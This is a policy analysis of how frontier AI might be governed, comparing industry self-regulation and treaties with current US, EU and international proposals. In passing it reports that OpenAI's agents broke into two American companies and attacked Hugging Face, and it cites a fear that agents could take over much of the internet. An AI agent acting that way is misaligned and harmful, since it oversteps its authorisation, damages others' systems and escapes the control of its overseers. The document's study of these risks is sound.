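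Because present tests often give unclear results, who bears the burden of proof could matter more than the threshold. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review make the developer show that its model is safe, so work stops if the result is unclear. If auditors instead have to show that the model is dangerous, work continues.

The threshold would need frequent revision as methods improve. Under one draft treaty, states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, while other researchers recommend a review every couple of months. Few treaties change that often, so states would probably have to let a technical body revise the threshold.

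Model audits also conflict with the Chinese position as Chatham House describes it, because auditors can't examine a model thoroughly without access to the confidential material that China wants to protect. Inspectors who only count chips or measure power need to see much less of it. An agreement that started with data centres and added model audits later would be easier for China to accept, although at first it could regulate only the amount of development, not its quality.

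### What the United States and China have discussed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Discussions of global AI governance are therefore no longer quite at the standstill that Chatham House attributed to the contest between the two countries.

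President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026).

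An incident channel could be useful even without a treaty. If an AI agent from one country broke into systems in the other, as OpenAI's agents broke into two American companies in July, officials could explain what had happened before anyone mistook it for an attack. But neither government has announced a limit on training, a way to count chips or a right to inspect anything. "Human control" is also too vague to verify, since every developer says it keeps its models under control.

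The new American chip rule took effect in the same month as the Shenzhen talks. The rule makes an agreement more valuable to China, because China could ask for easier access to chips in return for accepting limits. It also gives China a reason to see any American proposal for a slowdown as another attempt to hold it back. The two governments have not said whether chip controls are open to negotiation, though a treaty that rationed computing power could hardly avoid the question.

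## What self-regulation and treaties achieved in other fields

AI companies and governments have been trying out promises and rules for only a few years, while other industries and sciences have records that go back half a century. The five cases below differ in whether the rules were binding and whether anyone checked compliance, so they are relevant to the arguments for both developer practices and common rules.

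| Case | Were the rules binding? | Who checked? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, US chemical industry, from 1989 | Only as a condition of belonging to the trade association | The companies themselves, joined by outside auditors from 2005 |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, from 1979 | Not in law, but leaving could cost an operator its insurance | The institute's inspectors, alongside the government's |
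| Asilomar and recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Not at first, but from 1976 for federally funded research | Fellow scientists, then universities and funders |
| Biological Weapons Convention, from 1975 | Yes | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, from 1989 | Yes | Governments reported their own figures, and scientists measured the air |

### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. American manufacturers responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member of their trade association had to adopt. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no levels of performance. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing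 waste but let each one decide by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

King and Lenox tested the programme using data on 3,606 plants from a government register of toxic emissions, covering 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how poisonous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate, and compared members' progress with that of other companies.

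Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, so it is safer to conclude that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half, but non-members improved faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and customers may have put more pressure on companies that could not point to membership.

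Later findings were worse. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants. Plants in general were cutting pollution by 4 per cent a year, so this increase amounts to about three and a half years of lost progress.

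Membership does seem to have prevented accidents, between 0.7 and 3 a year for every 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. A likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while emissions mostly harm its neighbours. AI developers have a similar reason to prevent failures that damage their own products.

In 2002 the industry answered its critics by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it also made outside certification compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of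 accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. An auditor who confirms that a company has a good management system may not learn much about how well the company performs. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6 per cent since 2017, but without figures for non-members nobody can tell how much of the fall is due to the programme.

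### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the companies that ran American nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

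The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team of about 20 people to inspect each nuclear site every two years. A third are permanent inspectors, and the rest are on loan from other companies in the industry. They spend two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the site and up to two more on their findings. INPO then grades the site from 1 to 5. Once a year its president reads out every grade at a private meeting of all the operators' chief executives, and anyone whose plant got a 4 has to explain why at the meeting. The operators' joint insurer also sees the grades and charges well-run plants less. In 2010 all this cost $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor.

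INPO supplied expertise and influential criticism at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but only the government could close the plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors found serious problems there, including staff asleep at work. When the owner did too little, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

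INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) records that a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 per cent and most plants had no such shutdowns. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen by a factor of seven. INPO can't prove that it caused all these improvements, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Operators also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

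Both sets of inspectors missed the danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where leaks had badly corroded the top of the reactor vessel by 2002. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, calls the corrosion the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. INPO had given the plant its top grade, according to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare.

Observers disagree about how much INPO depends on the government. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) found that INPO had no legal authority over operators and that the regulator did not routinely use INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. Two other accounts imply that operators had much more to fear than a bad review from INPO. King and Lenox, drawing on the work of Joseph Rees, describe the regulator as a "gorilla in the closet" that INPO could call on. Devanney, who writes about nuclear power,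 considers money more important. Under American law, operators share the cost of a major accident at any plant, and a company outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

That arrangement is now under strain. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors has joined INPO's scheme for suppliers, although others may. The regulator plans to inspect existing plants less, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture. A government that relies on self-regulation in this way may weaken the threat that helped make it work.

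### Biologists who stopped for seven months

In July 1974 a group of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to suspend work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had assessed the risks. Many objected, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

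The pause lasted only until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume the research with safeguards. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives their two principles: researchers should plan containment as part of every experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based on these principles in 1976. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* explains that the guidelines were binding on NIH-funded researchers and that NIH relaxed the guidelines as scientists learned more about the risks. They also influenced private companies. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization helped to develop similar guidance in Europe.

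Scientists therefore relied on goodwill alone for less than two years. After that, anyone who broke the rules could lose their funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, tried a recombinant DNA treatment on patients in Italy and Israel without his university's approval. The guidelines did not prevent the experiment, but he lost federal grants as a result.

The scientists had motives besides caution. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg as later recalling a fear that public debate would bring "crippling restrictions", and *Pathogen Security* credits the scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting first. Advocates of developer practices can cite this as a success for self-government, though binding conditions on public funding helped it succeed.

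Asilomar showed that competing scientists can stop for a few months if they know when they will decide whether to start again. It cannot show that voluntary restraint prevents disasters, because the danger turned out to be much smaller than many had feared. Researchers have since carried out millions of recombinant DNA experiments without documented harm to public health.

### A weapons ban without inspectors

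In 1969 President Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention followed, and came into force in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the convention, as the work of states, with Asilomar, as the work of individual scientists. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

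The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force.

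The case shows that cooperation in an assurance game can fail when nobody can check whether the others are cooperating. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the Americans had a secret programme too. The United States had kept its promise, but this did little to reassure people who could not verify it.

The Biological Weapons Convention may have done some good by making these weapons disreputable. Most countries have never tried to build them, though many probably had little use for them anyway. Governments spent years negotiating inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing military and commercial secrets. China now has a similar concern about inspections of its AI models.

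### An ozone treaty that drew countries in

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments banned CFCs almost completely. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help with their costs.

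The Montreal Protocol began without most of the world's countries, so CFC production could have moved to those outside it. To prevent this, members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later to stop selling to them. They also restricted imports of goods that contained CFCs.

An example with invented numbers shows why such limits can lead countries to join. Suppose joining would cost a country $10 million in new equipment, and the country earns $40 million from exports the treaty would restrict. If members buy a tenth of those exports, staying out costs the country $4 million, so it stays out. Once members buy more than a quarter, joining is cheaper. Each country that joins makes staying out more expensive for the rest.

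The economist Scott Barrett gives these trade limits much of the credit for the treaty's wide membership. The fund mattered too, since China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the other members had agreed to it. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty, and countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controls.

Industry support made it easier to agree on international limits for CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation but came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It could expect to sell the replacements, and a common rule would keep foreign competitors from undercutting it with CFCs.

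Countries report their own production under the Montreal Protocol, but scientists can check those reports against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Measurements in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The treaty survived years of violations because outsiders could detect them and roughly locate their source.

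### Conditions for success

Responsible Care and INPO each began after an accident that had damaged its whole industry's reputation, so a shared reputation cannot explain why their results differed so much. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think, without changing what its members do. INPO had fewer companies to watch, inspected them closely, and had a regulator and an insurer that could act on what it found. King likewise writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes tend to have outside pressure or the threat of regulation, impartial checks, and a way to revise the rules.

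The two treaties also differed in their incentives and verification. Under the Montreal Protocol, companies had affordable substitutes for the restricted chemicals, countries lost trade by staying out, and scientists could detect cheating from abroad. The Biological Weapons Convention offered no reward for joining and no way to detect cheating. The United States considered biological weapons dispensable because it had a nuclear arsenal, but the Soviet Union did not consider them dispensable.

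Five cases cannot prove that any of these conditions is necessary, or that all of them together are sufficient. Several conditions changed from one case to the next, so nobody can separate their effects. INPO, for example, might have worked without the insurer, or with twice as many members. The cases are also famous ones chosen for their differences, and a random sample of treaties and industry schemes might look quite different. Only the research on Responsible Care compares participants with similar outsiders. The conditions are best treated as a list of things to look for in AI, which cannot predict success.

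### How far AI companies could copy INPO

Frontier AI has few enough companies for a self-regulatory body like INPO, which oversaw 26 operators in 2010. Fewer companies than that build frontier models. However, an open-weight developer that stays outside such a body could matter as much as any member, and the reactor start-ups show that newcomers don't always see why they should join.

AI companies only partly share a reputation. A serious accident at one could bring strict laws for all, as nuclear operators feared after Three Mile Island. But a rival's accident is also an opportunity, because an AI company's customers can switch to a competitor the same day, which households could not do with nuclear operators. Unlike nuclear operators, AI companies have no duty to pay for one another's accidents. Governments could impose one, which would give each company a financial reason to worry about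 its least careful competitor.

The lack of a sanction is a bigger problem. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the parts of a safety system that already exist in the United States, including voluntary commitments, government testing before release and new laws in California, New York and Illinois. These mostly involve tests, reports and audits, and none is a licence that an official could revoke. The European Union comes closer, because its AI Act allows the European Commission to order a dangerous model off the European market. An American evaluator who found an AI company's equivalent of Peach Bottom could tell the government and perhaps the press, but no regulator would have clear authority to close the laboratory.

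Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful. They draw lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power, where industry groups helped to improve safety, and make recommendations to AI industry groups and national regulators. RAND describes four possible ways of improving AI security, ranging from self-regulation to standards enforced by government. One is an industry-led consortium that certifies its members. The outside evaluators that companies promised under the White House accord could become the start of such a body. Without penalties, though, the accord is more like Responsible Care after 2005, when auditors' visits made no measurable difference.

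INPO might be hard to copy, even with a regulator behind it. The Deepwater Horizon commission warned that oil companies used more varied and faster-changing technology than nuclear operators, had more secrets to protect from competitors, and worried about antitrust law. All of this applies to AI. Nuclear inspectors also knew fairly well what a safe plant looked like, while AI evaluators often can't tell whether a model is safe. The commission recommended that oil companies imitate INPO, but it concluded that an industry's own policing could supplement but not replace government oversight.

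### How far an AI treaty could copy Montreal

Whether AI has cheap substitutes depends on what a treaty would require. If it required weapons classifiers that add about 1 per cent to running costs, companies could comply almost as easily as refrigerator makers switched gases. A treaty that slowed the development of more capable models would be harder to comply with, because developers have no other product that does the same job.

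Penalties for staying out of a treaty look more promising, because members could refuse to sell advanced chips, chip-making machines and cloud computing to countries that rejected the rules. This would work best on countries without a chip industry. China is already under export controls, so easier access to chips would be a better incentive for it than a new ban. The Montreal Protocol likewise combined trade limits with payments to poorer countries.

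How easily violations can be detected depends on what a treaty restricts. Outsiders can spot large data centres, as they could CFC emissions, so a treaty on data centres might achieve something like the Montreal Protocol's record. But a small team could hide dangerous research much as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme. A ban on such research would probably be as hard to verify as the Biological Weapons Convention, and it could take a defector to reveal a violation.

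### Faster change and larger prizes

All these institutions took shape slowly by the standards of AI. Chemical companies took 16 years to move from grading themselves to mandatory outside certification. INPO first warned about Peach Bottom more than three years before the executives lost their jobs. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first scientific warning about CFCs. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford considers the progression from voluntary practice to law normal and often useful, but fears that AI is advancing too quickly for it. He adds that industries usually improve their rules after failures, but that a bad enough AI failure might leave nobody to learn from it.

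Self-regulation can still begin quickly, however. Nuclear operators founded INPO within nine months of Three Mile Island, and biologists began their moratorium almost as soon as Berg's group asked for it. Both groups were small and their members already knew one another, as the heads of the leading AI companies do. The nuclear industry also acted without a catastrophe, since the accident at Three Mile Island caused no known deaths. The AI break-ins of 2026 could prompt similar action if companies and governments treat them as a warning.

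The larger reward for cheating in AI is a harder problem. A chemical company that ignored its code saved some money on pollution controls. Nuclear operators mostly sold power in their own regions at prices set by regulators, so a careless operator could not take its neighbours' customers. Illegal CFC producers were making a cheap ingredient for foam. An AI developer that breaks an agreement might win a large part of a huge market, and its government might also expect a military advantage. The closest of the five cases is the Soviet biological programme. The Soviet government thought its security was at stake, and it cheated on a vast scale for as long as outsiders could not inspect the programme.

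The more a party can gain by cheating, the sooner it needs to be caught. CFC-11 emissions rose for about six years before scientists reported the increase. The delay did limited damage because the ozone layer changes over decades. An AI developer that cheated undetected for six years would release many generations of models in that time.

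## Whether voluntary practices prepare the way for law or delay it

Nuclear operators took their own inspectors seriously partly because a government regulator backed those inspectors, and the biologists' moratorium led within two years to binding conditions on public funding. Some people in AI policy hope for a similar progression, in which companies find out which safety measures are practical and legislators then require them. Others fear that company promises give legislators an excuse to do nothing.

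### From company practice to legal duty

In the optimistic view, one company tries a safety measure and shows that it can still do business. Others adopt similar measures, which makes it harder to argue that the measure is impractical. A legislature then requires it of every developer, including those that had refused to adopt it.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains why Anthropic at first asked legislators for so little. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. Legislators could later use these disclosures to write stricter rules.

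By June Amodei thought that time had come. He proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with compulsory outside testing and government power to block or withdraw a model. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, which had proved very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic had discovered and announced this itself, so the company's own tests did more to change his mind than the disclosure laws did.

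### What legislators took from companies and what they left

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the state's first attempt to require AI safety practices by law. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and submit to outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although all three had promised some of the same things in Seoul a few months earlier. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

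A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic supported the bill and pointed out that leading developers already did much of what it required.

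SB 53 stops a company from quietly ignoring its framework, but the company still decides what the framework contains. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, but it did not prevent this.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and a far smaller share for Anthropic or OpenAI. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that ban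 out of the final law.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits, though these start only in 2028.

The European Union passed a law first and then worked out the practices. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but gives little detail on how. In 2025, after consulting companies and campaigners, independent experts drafted a code of practice that supplies the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses has to show the European Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

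| Law | What it makes compulsory | What it leaves to companies |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publishing and following a safety framework, reporting incidents within 15 days | What the framework requires, and whether to have an outside audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, but with incident reports within 72 hours | Whether to release a dangerous model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar disclosure, with annual independent audits from 2028 | How fast to advance |
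| EU AI Act, with its code | Assessing and reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents | What level of risk is acceptable, within limits the Commission can challenge |

These laws mostly require what careful companies were already doing. None requires a long wait between models or security against the most capable state hackers, which no company had achieved on its own. Turning voluntary practices into law can therefore bring careless developers closer to the careful ones, but it does little to make the careful ones safer. It is also slow, since two years passed between the first frontier safety policy and SB 53.

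### How a promise can take the place of a law

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, took the sceptical view in a newsletter titled *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, published soon after the 2024 Seoul summit. A voluntary commitment may even make a law less likely, because officials who obtained it can say that they have acted, and companies can argue that a law would duplicate what they already do.

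In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI's aim of avoiding overlapping requirements was reasonable, but its proposal would have let a developer satisfy a state law by signing a voluntary agreement.

The White House had a similar argument in May 2026 over an executive order, which President Trump withdrew. The order would have let companies submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support, but that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led a late push against it. Sacks, an adviser to Trump, worried among other things that the voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory, according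 to a White House official quoted in *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*.

A new version about twelve days later cut the testing period from 90 days to 30. In NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, Sacks calls the cut a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

Sacks's reported worry that voluntary testing might lead to mandatory rules is good evidence that voluntary practices can prepare the way for law, because he opposed such rules. But the new order also shows how opponents like him can limit what a voluntary scheme achieves. If a scheme never delays a release, legislators cannot learn from it whether delays are workable.

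The White House accord of September 2026 could also either prepare the way for law or delay it. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president rejected working with China on AI safety while promoting the accord. Yet Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

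A defender of the accord can argue that companies could start work on it at once, while an international agreement might take years. That is a good reason to have the accord, but it is not a reason to stop seeking an agreement, since a government can do both.

Nobody can observe the laws that legislators would have passed if companies had promised nothing, so the size of this effect is unknown. Three states and the European Union passed laws despite the pledges. Congress has passed no comparable law, but other obstacles seem to have mattered more, particularly competition with China and a dispute over whether federal law should override state laws (preemption).

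In March 2026 Sacks said that Congress could pass a bipartisan AI law within months (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like*, 2026). In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The draft offered twice-yearly audits of frontier laboratories in return, but House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

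### How developers came to ask for common rules

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for global coordination, according to Axios. The following month, about a week after news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees across the industry published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces its text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatures.

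The statement warns that automated AI research could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results. Society may then need to "buy time", but competition gives companies and governments a strong reason not to "unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

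This is close to the central premise of the case for common rules. The people making that case, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, know the pressure at first hand. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and xAI was the most noticeable absence. By one count on the day of publication, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, as had 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of those at Google and DeepMind. Senior people were much more likely to sign.

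Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement played down the danger. The statement says society "may need" time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but Soares doubted that either would do much to restrain a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz would also have preferred stronger wording, but thought it would have attracted fewer signatures.

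In September Amodei moved from preparing to slow down to asking companies to slow down. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how later ones might go wrong. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from the models, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in OpenAI's incident could take over much of the internet.

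Amodei's plan has three steps, which different people would have to take:

1. **One company alone.** Each developer gives outside evaluators the access an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of others.
2. **Democracies together.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
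3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps need not come in order, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others. Under the plan, each company's only individual task is to let outsiders see what it does. Limiting the speed of progress is part of the second step, in which companies act together.

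### Anthropic's proposed law and its own trial of it

At the end of November, Amodei outlined a five-part American law and described what Anthropic was already doing along the same lines. The table combines his essay with details from Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) and Anthropic's safety policy.

| What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
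|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally | Publishes a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with a power to block releases and training | Has paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve |
| Evaluators with the access of an employee | Has started working with such evaluators |
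| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve later ones | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
| Limits on training or using models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities | Has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

The voluntary steps are weaker than the proposed duties, and the difference is largest where delay is involved. The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects with a model of how AI research might automate itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the median results:

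- A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would put off the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five.
- A 14-day wait, if kept up throughout this period, would put them off by about two and four weeks.
- A six-week delay in one training run would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime.

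Lifland considers these figures highly uncertain and thinks the last is slightly too low. The estimate for the legal wait also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. A wait that applied only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", as Amodei proposes, might achieve less, because companies could improve their models in smaller steps.

The 14-day wait may be more useful as a test than as a delay. Earlier laws copied measures that companies had found affordable, but here Anthropic is trying out an expensive one so that a legislature could later require a longer wait. Embedded evaluators could report whether Anthropic's researchers found ways around the wait, which Congress would want to know before writing a rule.

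Amodei would also let a government agency stop a company from training a model at all. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this close to a licence to train. Parekh contrasts it with the proposal OpenAI's leaders published the same day, which named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

Amodei prefers limits based on what a model can do and how safe it is. Such limits reward companies for making their models safer, but they depend on tests that often give unclear results. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He still supports giving government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less than government to weigh the public's interest against their own.

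Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry standards body. It could turn several companies' practices into one written standard, which a law could then refer to. One model for giving such a body authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority in the United States. It is a private organisation that writes rules for stockbrokers and disciplines them, but the law requires most brokers to join and a government commission oversees its work. An AI standards body would lack that authority over companies if they could leave it.

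### Why companies don't simply slow down

One objection to all these proposals is that companies that want a slower race could slow down on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed work on new models, so the pressure to race can be resisted.

Developers have still done very little on their own. Häggström, who has long written about AI risk, mocks the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes six more generations of Claude separate today's models from far more dangerous ones. Even if every wait delayed the next generation by the full 14 days, the total would be 84 days. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but he now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

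Anthropic's critics are right that it could wait longer than 14 days. Going by the race models, though, longer waits would do less good if rivals carried on, so the objection is a better reason to ask more of Anthropic than to do without a law.

### Whether developers should write the rules

Critics also accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks used the term for Amodei's November plan. Sacks favours voluntary schemes, so he has his own position to defend, but the concern is reasonable. A law based on a leading company's practices costs that company little, because it already follows them. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company that earned $500 million and 0.02 per cent for one that earned $50 billion.

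To prevent this, the state laws exempt smaller companies from their main duties, and Amodei's principles would apply only at or near the frontier. Lawfare notes that start-ups doubt whether such exemptions spare them in practice. Exemptions also carry a safety risk, since a small company could one day build a dangerous model.

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. He is particularly doubtful about evaluators who work inside a company. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei offers as a precedent, have influence because the government sends them and can impose large fines. Evaluators without that backing might earn a fifth as much as the employees they work beside, and many would eventually apply for a job at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed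 in 2001.

Karpf's criticism applies to the voluntary version of the scheme. By November Amodei was asking Congress to make evaluators compulsory, which answers part of the criticism. That still leaves the question of who pays the evaluators, but a regulator could employ them and charge the companies, as one of the main American bank supervisors does.

Capture can also make rules too weak, which seems the greater danger with Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October 2026. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Politico's account of the bill, under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they hurt nobody and did little economic damage. To block a similar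 model before a worse attack, officials would have had to prove that much greater harm was imminent.

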